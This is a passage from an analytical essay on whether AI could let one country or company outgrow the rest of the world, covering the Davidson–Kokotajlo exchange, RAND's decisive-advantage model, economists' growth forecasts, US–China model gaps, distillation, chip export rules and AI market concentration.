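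Kokotajlo, who wrote the 2019 argument about gradual progress, thinks the leader would need much less effort. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he pointed out that spies and engineers work at human speed. If the leader's technology advanced at 100 times the normal pace, a copy that took a year to make would be a century out of date. Spying would also become harder once AI systems had replaced the employees who might leak secrets.

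Davidson replied that followers would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, since a copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo had been imagining followers with no comparable AI. Davidson then estimated that in a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who are also much smarter and think four times faster. He accepted that copying might be too slow in that case.

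Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagree about what happens next. Davidson expects the software explosion to slow down, after which followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If building up factories and robots takes many more years, the followers would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the leader to have more than half of the world's useful machinery by then. So the outcome depends on how fast robots can build robots, which nobody has observed yet.

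### Who would be left behind next?

Davidson's last objection is that the winners might turn on one another. If 100 people each controlled 1% of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who sees this coming might refuse to join the first bloc.

He gives several answers and finds two especially convincing. A bloc of democracies might hold together because no smaller group of members could use their shared ideology as an excuse to break away. If the winner is a single country, its government can stop one part of the economy from abandoning the rest.

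A reader on the forum questioned the answer about governments, arguing that a government can stand up to its richest citizens because the population backs it, and that people whose work is no longer needed may have little power to offer. The same loss of power makes AI-enabled coups possible. A country's economy could outgrow the rest of the world's while most of its own people were left behind.

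### Claiming the solar system

Outgrowing the rest of the world wouldn't make an economic lead permanent. Technology presumably has physical limits, and once the leader reached them, its growth would stop and others could catch up.

Davidson thinks the leader could prevent this by taking resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so capturing all of it could raise output about a billionfold, or 30 doublings. Suppose a country with 90% of the world economy claimed 90% of the solar system. Its share would be no larger than before, but keeping that share would no longer depend on having better technology. Even if others copied its machines, they would have only a tenth of the energy to run them.

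A country with 60% of the world economy might even get much more than 60% of the solar system if the first to arrive can take everything. Davidson leaves open whether that is possible. Other countries would also have a strong reason to intervene before that happened, and he deliberately excludes war from the essay.

Winter-Levy objected that nuclear deterrence would still protect much poorer countries, and Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. Even with 99% of the world's output, the leader therefore could not dominate completely unless its technology also let it disarm everyone else.

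### Could one company do it?

In an appendix, Davidson considers it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company is better coordinated than a country, so it could more easily refuse deals that spread its technology. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's chips.

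The company would also need physical capital, meaning factories, machines and buildings. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion worth and has nine months before a rival's AI catches up. If its machines could build copies of themselves every month, its capital would double nine times, to $512 trillion. But Davidson estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI. At that rate, the company would need nearly nine years to match the rest of the world.

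After criticism from a reader, Davidson decided to start counting from the end of the software explosion, when the company's AI would be far more capable and its robots might multiply faster. He now thinks the most plausible version has a six-month lead, $250 billion of physical capital, and robots that double in a month at first and then faster. The company's capital would have to double every 17 days on average to overtake the rest of the world in six months, and he still thinks this probably wouldn't happen.

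Suppliers could also hold out for a large share of the profits. ASML, for instance, could wait six months and work with a rival. Kokotajlo suggests that a company with superintelligent AI could buy ASML, bribe its staff to switch sides or build its own machines with parts from ASML's suppliers. Davidson answers that getting around ASML would take many months, and the company's lead is only six months. The company would also need its own government to let it build enough industry to threaten the state.

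### RAND's model of a widening gap

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models when a lead shrinks by itself and when it grows. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower cannot restore the balance. It doesn't give the leader the power to coerce anyone. The report calls falling behind "essentially permanent" in its preface, but concludes that the advantage need not last for ever, because the feedback could change.

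The model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower: how much better the leader's AI is (the technology gap), how much more widely its economy uses AI (the deployment gap), and how much more equipment it has to run AI on (the hardware gap). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of zero means that the two are equal, and doubling a gap squares the ratio. If the leader's AI is twice as good as the follower's, doubling the technology gap makes it four times as good, and doubling the gap again makes it 16 times as good.

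The leader begins with a head start of between three months and two years. Once that has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

Change in technology gap = a × technology gap + β × deployment gap

Change in deployment gap = b × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap

Change in hardware gap = c × hardware gap + μ × income gap

a, b and c are the rates at which each gap would grow or shrink by itself. If a rate is negative, the gap closes as the follower copies and catches up. At −0.14, for example, it halves in about five years. In the model, b and c are always negative, but a can be positive, which means that better AI helps the leader improve its AI even faster.

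The other numbers describe how the gaps affect one another. β is how much a developer learns from having its AI in use, ρ is how strongly improvements in AI encourage wider use, and μ is how much extra income goes into hardware. If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, the shortage slows deployment, and learning depends on the hardware gap instead. The income gap combines the technology and deployment gaps with the difference in ordinary capital, which can adjust quickly or slowly.

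### Three ways for the gap to grow

In this model, an intelligence explosion is any case where a is positive. Even a small value has a large effect over time. If a is 0.1 and nothing else widens the gap, a leader whose AI is twice as good as the follower's will have AI that is four times as good after seven years and about 168 times as good after 20.

A lead can also grow when a is negative. In what Sytsma calls the development flywheel, wider use of AI improves the technology, and better technology leads to wider use. With plenty of hardware, the lead widens if

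β × ρ > a × b

If a and b are both −0.2, their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09. Because the second product is larger, the two gaps widen each other faster than copying closes them.

When hardware is scarce, the lead can widen through reinvestment. The leader earns more, spends some of the extra income on data centres, runs more AI, learns from it and earns more still. This happens if

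β × μ > a × (c + μ)

Suppose a and c are −0.2 and β is 0.9. If μ is 0.1, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the lead grows. If μ is 0.01, the left side is 0.009 and the right side is 0.038, so the lead shrinks. Sytsma treats 0.1 as equivalent to spending 10% of national income a year on AI infrastructure, a wartime level of effort. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 was about 0.4% of world output.

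A shortage of chips therefore doesn't necessarily help the follower. It slows both sides, but the richer side can buy its way out sooner.

### What happened in the simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges, ran the model 4,000 times and followed each run for 20 years. The results varied with the length of the head start and the speed at which capital adjusts:

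| Head start | Lead shrank, fast capital | Lead shrank, slow capital | Hundredfold income gap, fast capital | Hundredfold income gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start hardly changed how often the lead shrank, because it only sets the initial gap, and the feedback determines whether that gap grows or shrinks. A longer head start also made extreme outcomes more common. To become 100 times as rich as the follower in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

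In the remaining runs, just over a quarter of the total, the lead kept widening but did not reach a hundredfold. After 20 years, the leader was on average only about 30% richer. These runs still count as decisive by RAND's definition, though few people would call such a lead domination.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) included self-reinforcing AI progress. Another 80 reached it through hardware reinvestment. Only two did so through the flywheel, because a leader that uses more and more AI soon runs short of hardware. Sytsma's newsletter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about ten years with self-reinforcing progress and about 14.5 years without it.

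### Where the percentages come from

We can't use the simulations to estimate how likely a decisive advantage is. The value of a, which determines whether AI progress reinforces itself, was equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.30 and 0.50. Five eighths of that range is positive, so progress was self-reinforcing by assumption in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. The lead was bound to widen in all of those runs, because β, ρ and μ are never negative and the other feedbacks could only make it widen faster.

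About 78% of the runs with self-reinforcing progress reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without it, 82 did, or about 5%, and the lead shrank in more than half. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of self-reinforcing progress, and accepts everything else in the model, should therefore put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 20% rather than 50%.

The upper limit of 0.50 rests on several guesses. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's work on software progress and supposes that automation makes it four times as fast for the leader alone. He then assumes that half of this speed-up matters for the economy and that a quarter of it stays with the leader instead of spreading. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.2.

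The model also keeps the value of *a* fixed for the whole 20 years. When *a* is 0.50, AI that started twice as good as the follower's would end up better by a factor with more than 6,600 digits. Real progress would run into limits long before that, and copying might get easier as the gap grew. Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that if catch-up were stronger at larger gaps, the gap would become very large but would not grow forever.

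The model's more robust result is that a lead can keep growing even if technology spreads and AI never improves itself. But this requires strong learning from use or very heavy reinvestment, and nobody has measured either for AGI.

### Can the follower stop it?

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains, to slow both its research and its use of AI. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap in runs that would otherwise have reached one:

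| Policy | With self-reinforcing progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where strong denial failed, it delayed the hundredfold gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing progress and 6.9 years without it.

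Denial did so badly against self-reinforcing progress largely because of how the test represents denial. Even the strong version lowers a by only 0.06, so an a of 0.30 falls to 0.24 and the lead keeps widening. A policy that cut off the leader's chips might do much more, since AI research needs compute for experiments. The figures without self-reinforcement come from only about 80 runs, which is a separate problem.

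The report concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the runs with self-reinforcing progress, where strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower used it early enough. It fits the other runs less well, because strong denial worked about three times as often as weak denial at the same fivefold gap, and starting it somewhat earlier made little difference.

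It is also hard to see how the follower would carry out denial. The chip controls that Davidson describes work in the opposite direction, because the United States and its allies use their position in the supply chain to hold others back. A country whose income is a fifth of the leader's could do the same only if it controlled something the leader couldn't replace.

### What the model leaves out

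The model assumes that AI can do everything human workers do, so a shortage of people never holds an economy back. This matches strict definitions of AGI, but no current system comes close. An appendix relaxes the assumption and finds that a lead in deployment matters less while people still do much of the work. If AI and people each contribute half, for example, using 10% more AI adds only about 5% to the effective workforce. The gain approaches the full 10% only as AI takes over almost all the work.

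That appendix covers only cases in which AI can replace people fairly easily. If some essential work always needed a person, each extra AI worker would add less than the one before, and the supply of people would eventually limit both the leader and the follower.

The model also leaves out alliances, wars and AI that escapes control. It doesn't include trade in goods and services, which Davidson considers the main way that technology would spread. A few fixed numbers represent all the effects of German factories using American AI.

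The leader also gets its head start in technology, deployment and hardware together, but in reality different countries might lead in each. According to the newsletter summary, China is good at building infrastructure and using technology on a large scale, and could gain an advantage that way without having the best models. The first country to build AGI might then fall behind.

*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), a simulation of the American and Chinese economies, points in that direction. The United States keeps a stable lead while AI only assists human workers, because of its computing infrastructure and more mature technology. Once AI can produce things independently, the number and abilities of AI agents matter more. China then gradually narrows the gap and, under some conditions, overtakes the United States. Independent production by AI, which sets off Davidson's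 runaway growth, therefore helps the follower in this model. The three analyses differ mainly in what they assume about copying and about who can expand fastest.

### Will growth speed up that much?

Most economists expect far less growth than these arguments require. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of very accurate predictions. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, barely above its recent rate.

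The survey also described a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the median economist forecast growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s, while the median AI expert forecast 5.3%. The typical economist saw a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7%. At a steady 3.5%, the 14-year lead in Davidson's example would make the leader's economy about 62% larger than the follower's, compared with 50% at the start and far short of 128 times as large.

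The economists' most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. These forecasts already assume rapid progress in AI, so impressive new models don't refute them.

But electricity and computers made workers more productive without being able to replace them all, and Davidson's loop starts with full replacement. If AI can replace all workers, past technologies are a weaker guide. Erdil and Besiroglu, cited by Karger and colleagues, give even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly substitute for human labour. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews economists' models and calls their predictions of output after AGI "radically assumption-sensitive".

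Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long run mainly because they expect highly capable AI to have different economic effects, and much less because they expect it at different times. Better AI alone will therefore not settle the argument. The first real evidence of runaway growth would be a country's output continuing to accelerate as AI and robots took over its physical work as well as its office work.

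## How quickly do rivals catch up with the leader?

Davidson's argument and RAND's model both depend on how fast followers can copy the leader. So far, followers have been quick. The leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and most estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones.

### A four-month lead that lasted a week

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress.

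OpenAI caught up with Anthropic in about a week. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and on 17 November Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. OpenAI can't have done four months of research in eight days, so it must have had most of the new model already. The five-point gap was between two products on one day, and the companies themselves were probably much closer. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic says the top American companies are usually at most a few months apart and usually lead Chinese developers by no more than six to 12 months.

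Five points is also small compared with the index's margin of error. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model from April 2026, a score of about 152, with a likely range of 148 to 159. That range covers more than nine months of progress. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the range suggests, because models that take the same tests share some of the same errors, but a lead of one or two points still means very little.

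### Chinese and open-weight models

American developers have held the record on the index since 2023. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind over that time, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In early 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index.

The last two figures don't seem to match, since eight points at 14 a year takes nearly seven months. Part of the explanation is probably that a gap can be measured back to when the leader reached the follower's level, or forward to when the follower will reach the leader's. Looking back, Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153, slightly more than K2.6, five months before the Beijing company Moonshot released it. But three days after that release, OpenAI released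 GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159, and at the usual pace a follower at K2.6's level would need more than six months to reach that score. The forward gap matters more for dominance because it is the time the leader has to use an ability that nobody else has, though nobody knows its length until the follower catches up.

Other groups have measured the gap differently. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, used both private and public tests, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a study by Britain's AI Security Institute. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, used METR's data on task length, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A later Tom's Hardware article, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat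 as models may fall behind*, gives Epoch AI's comparison of Claude Opus 5.5 with GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The engineer Sebastian Raschka counts the days since a closed model first reached an open model's score, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026).

| Measured by | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Leading Chinese open-weight models | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 for most of 2025) |
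| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, autumn 2026 | GLM 5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |

Raschka's figure is the lowest partly because he counts from the day a model comes out. A follower's lag then grows by a day each day until its next release, so by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro's score was 93 days behind. The gap also depends on the scale, since K3.1 Pro scores 8% below Fable 5.2 on the older scale that Raschka uses but 28% below it (47 against 65) on the current index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

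Percentages can be even more misleading than months, because a small percentage gap can represent months of progress. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 came out eight months apart but differ by only about 5% on Epoch's scale. Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), but that gap may be larger than it sounds.

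### What a single score leaves out

An index averages scores across skills, so it hides how uneven a model's abilities are. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, beat every other tested model at writing code for the visible parts of websites, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, it scored about 39%, while some American models scored close to 90%. A country that wanted AI for weapons research would care far more about the math result.

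Developers can also train towards well-known benchmarks, so public scores can understate the gap. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to the American models of the time, but on CAISI's private tests it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the result. It also found the gap widening, while Artificial Analysis found it fairly steady. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, also judged that the model did better on benchmarks than it would in practice.

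A score also doesn't show how many copies of a model its owner has the chips to run.

### Knowing that something works

A leader's success shows rivals what is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because developers put serious effort into something once another developer has shown it can be done. A small team of academics with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several developers produced reasoning models within months, some of them with several times less compute.

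Imitation saves money because most research spending goes on finding out what works. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million on the final training of models it released. A follower that knew exactly which methods had worked could in principle skip most of the rest, but actual followers skip less. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai also spend far more on experiments than on final training runs. Even a follower with perfect information would need about three months to train a new model, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

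*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, depending on the method of averaging. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute could match the leader's present model in about seven to ten months. That is close to the gap that Epoch AI and CAISI found, so a shortage of chips could explain most of it.

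A leader can easily keep some of what it knows from rivals by not publishing its methods, and the big American companies now publish much less than they did. But selling a model still reveals that such a model is possible. Secrecy also affects the gap less than one might expect, because leaders learn from followers too. DeepSeek has published several methods for saving compute, and a company with ten times as many chips can also use those methods.

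### Training on the leader's answers

Followers can also learn from the leader's products. In distillation, a developer sends questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. In September, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million suspect exchanges, which it attributed to Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and others. Moonshot says the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from its own design changes.

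People disagree about how much distillation helps. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) calls it a good way to start training a reasoning model but denies that it is the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds the impact of the three campaigns "very mixed". Distillation also works less well on small models. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 80% on a set of hard competition problems. Of the versions DeepSeek distilled from it, one with 32 billion parameters scored 73% and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%.

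According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that the top American companies have about 16 times the compute of their Chinese rivals. The institute estimated that this advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, but that distillation cuts the lead by about 6.5 months.

A sixteenfold difference in compute is four doublings, so on these figures each doubling is equivalent to a little over three months. Recovering 6.5 months is therefore like doubling compute twice, to four times as much. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion using a different method, guessing that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute "several times" without closing it. Both estimates are based on few experiments.

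American companies have begun to restrict distillation, in which rivals train on their models' output, by hiding the models' full reasoning and looking for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. But resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign addresses, and some also sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers. A model that writes software also has to show the customer the finished code and many of the steps it took. Rivals can run that code to check it, then train on whatever works.

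One company can't stop distillation alone. As data from Claude and OpenAI's models became harder to get, Moonshot began distilling from Google's and Meta's, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. To end distillation completely, every leading developer would have to sell its best models only to customers it trusted and give up the income from everyone else.

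### Staff, theft and open weights

Researchers who change employer take what they know with them. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, doesn't enforce contracts that bar people from joining a competitor, so a company there has to keep its staff by paying them well. High pay works better against Chinese rivals than against other American companies. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom still did six years later. But those who return to China, such as Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, can matter a great deal.

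Theft is the fastest way for a rival to catch up, because a stolen model needs no training. Guarding against it takes time as well as money. Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to make its parameters harder to steal. Amodei called that delay "very substantial", and it is longer than many of the leads that American companies have had over one another.

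The last channel is open-weight releases. A leader can choose not to make any, but it can't stop a follower from publishing a model. When Moonshot releases a model's parameters, every other company and country with enough hardware gets a system a few months behind the frontier. Anyone trying to dominate the world would need a large lead over the best open-weight model as well as over their nearest rival.

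The hardware needed to run large open models limits who can use them. Kimi K3's parameters take up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's setup for running it uses at least 64 specialised chips. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

### The chip rule of November 2026

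The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but its rules did not cover renting them, so Chinese companies could train models in Southeast Asia on Nvidia chips that they couldn't legally import. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for data centres outside the United States that supply Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Operators that already supply that much have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

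Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers foreign suppliers. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that if Moonshot lost all access to foreign computing power, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to 12 or more. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027.

A company that releases models less often is further behind on average, even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose each model is five months behind when it is released. With a release every six months, the gap grows to 11 months before the next one and averages eight. With a release every 12 months, it grows to 17 months and averages 11. The rule would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average gap, or less if the company released smaller updates in between.

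Moonshot might avoid part of this. It has been looking for computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed by VOA, expects the effect to vary because some Chinese developers already train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips. He thinks it will be clear in 2027 whether Chinese chips can handle long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the campaign against distillation to have an effect sooner than the chip rule, because companies use distilled data mainly to refine existing models but need huge amounts of compute to train models from scratch.

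### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) presents two scenarios for how American policy might affect the country's lead over China. In the first, the government stops chip smuggling, the rental of chips abroad and distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028. In the second, the government does little. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains an advantage by putting them to use faster and selling them cheaply abroad.

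Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that it wants the government to restrict. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses it of holding unquestioned beliefs and ignoring evidence against them. The lower end of Anthropic's range is still plausible. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not learn from American ones.

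The upper end, a 24-month lead, is much harder to reach. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector. At the Institute for Progress's rate of a little over three months of lead per doubling of compute, that would give a lead of about 11 months. A 24-month lead would take roughly 170 times the compute. Anthropic argues that the advantage will compound, because compute is also used to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and AI will increasingly run those experiments. If so, the lead would be longer than the Institute's rate implies.

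Even in the first scenario, Anthropic expects a continuing contest rather than an outright winner. It warns in its paper that the word "race" can falsely suggest a finish line.

### Does copying speed up when invention does?

All the gaps measured so far come from a period when people did most of the research. Davidson and Kokotajlo discussed what happens once AI does it. Kokotajlo had in mind followers who copy at human speed, while Davidson meant followers whose own AI speeds up copying as much as invention.

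A formula shows how both could be right:

Age of the finished copy = time that unaided people need × leader's speed ÷ follower's copying speed

In Kokotajlo's example, engineers without AI take a year to copy the leader's technology. The leader advances at 100 times the normal pace during that year, so the finished copy is a century out of date. If AI makes the engineers ten times as fast, they finish in about five weeks and the copy is ten years out of date. If it makes them 100 times as fast, the copy is one year out of date, as it would be today.

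Kokotajlo accepted that copying might speed up almost a hundredfold if countries such as Germany and Brazil had their own equally good AI, but he doesn't expect them to have it in time. In AI 2027, a scenario he co-wrote, a project six months behind the leader still doesn't have AI as good as the best human researchers when the leader's algorithms are improving at 100 times the normal pace. He also thinks a leader would use those months to slow its rivals through sabotage or politics.

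So the answer depends on how good the followers' AI is while the leader is pulling away, and that depends partly on whether they can rent the leader's AI. Davidson points out that two evenly matched American companies would compete for German customers, including those who wanted help copying American products. A company that had no close rival and made those products itself could refuse to help. The number of suppliers therefore affects how fast everyone else can catch up.

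The measured gaps can help test whether copying speeds up along with invention. If followers are seven months behind and the pace of invention doubles, as METR thinks it has at Anthropic, the gap stays at seven months unless copying speeds up too. Those seven months would then contain 14 months of progress at the old pace. If copying also doubles in speed, the gap shrinks to three and a half months. The latest estimates don't show it shrinking like that, and Tom's Hardware reports that it could grow to nine months. But American companies were blocking distillation over the same period, so this isn't yet good evidence for Kokotajlo's view.

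### Why the real lead may be larger

Public comparisons include only models that developers have released. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came from a model that the public couldn't use. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and Amodei has now paused general releases of new frontier models until the company is better at spotting misuse.

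Holding a model back also keeps rivals from distilling it. If American companies delayed every release by six months, Chinese developers would be learning from models six months older. The gap between released models might hardly change, while the gap between the models in each side's laboratories stayed the same or grew. The American companies would lose income from their newest models, which helps pay for chips. If Chinese companies started holding back their own best models, public comparisons would understate their abilities too.

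How quickly rivals caught up in the past may also be a poor guide to the future. Until recently, a follower with few chips could partly make up for the shortage with talented researchers, and China has many. As AI does more of the research, developers need chips to run the AI researchers as well as the experiments. With 16 times the compute, a leader could run about 16 times as many copies of the same model. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that AI did not yet help research enough to change the competition, but expected that it would within a few years. The gap in ability could then widen even if the gap in chips stayed the same.

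## Is the AI market likely to end with one supplier?

A company doesn't need a long technical lead to win most of a market. Google has handled most of the world's web searches for two decades, although rival search engines do much the same job. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) asks whether AI could become similarly concentrated. It lists four forces that left online markets with one or two dominant companies: high fixed costs with low running costs, network effects, learning from users' data, and customers' reluctance to switch.

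They had to revise their paper as the market changed. When they circulated a first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. OpenAI and Microsoft products that ran on OpenAI's models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI that year. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4.

### Why one big supplier is cheaper

Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on training new models, and another $20 a year on computing for each customer. Its average cost depends heavily on how many customers it has:

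| Customers | Training cost per customer | Total cost per customer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $1,000 | $1,020 |
| 100 million | $100 | $120 |
| 1 billion | $10 | $30 |

At a price of $40, a company with a billion customers makes a profit of $10 billion a year, while one with 100 million loses $80 on each customer. Generality increases the advantage of size, because a developer can sell the same model to lawyers, programmers and people planning a holiday.

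Rising training costs also reduce the number of companies that the market can support. If customers pay AI companies $60 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, the market can support at most six companies that each spend $10 billion a year on training. If each company's training costs rise to $30 billion and nothing else changes, the market can support only two. Korinek and Vipra see this as a growing force towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve a market more cheaply than several. But the market is growing too, and in 2024 they couldn't tell whether it or training costs would grow faster.

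Anthropic's revenue has so far grown faster than its spending on research and development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, while research and development spending was about five times as high.

### How a price war removes the profit

Now suppose two companies have equally good models and 500 million customers each. Each spends $40 per customer, half of it on training, and charges $50, so each makes $5 billion a year. If one cuts its price to $49 and wins everybody, it makes $19 billion and the other loses the $10 billion it spent on training. The other company therefore cuts its price to $48, and so on. Neither has a reason to stop until the price reaches $20, which covers only the running costs and leaves each company with a $10 billion loss.

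Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market of 2024 was close to it. Having a slightly better model isn't enough to recover the cost of training it. If one model is worth $5 a year more to each customer, its owner can charge just under $25 and win all one billion customers, but still lose about $5 billion. To cover the training cost, the model has to be worth over $10 a year more to each customer.

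*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) similarly argues that companies selling models to other businesses compete on price until they earn nothing and leave the market, unless something makes it difficult for customers to switch.

A price war can therefore lead to a monopoly. Korinek and Vipra recall that many online platforms competed intensely and lost money for years, until only one or a few were left and could charge what they liked. So the intense competition of 2026 is weak evidence that competition will last. Stronger evidence would be that new companies could enter the market once a survivor raised its prices. Elon Musk's xAI had a top-three model within 17 months of its founding, so entry was possible in 2024 for someone with enough money. Open-weight models make entry even easier, because a new company can sell access to one without training its own.

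### Network effects and learning from users

Unlike a telephone network, ChatGPT mostly doesn't become more useful to each user as more people join. This is a major difference between chatbots and earlier platforms.

OpenAI is trying to strengthen its network effect. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) describes "Sign in with ChatGPT", which lets people spend their ChatGPT allowance inside other companies' apps. 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026) reports 16 partners. If apps join because ChatGPT has the most users, and users stay because of the apps, the network effect could become strong.

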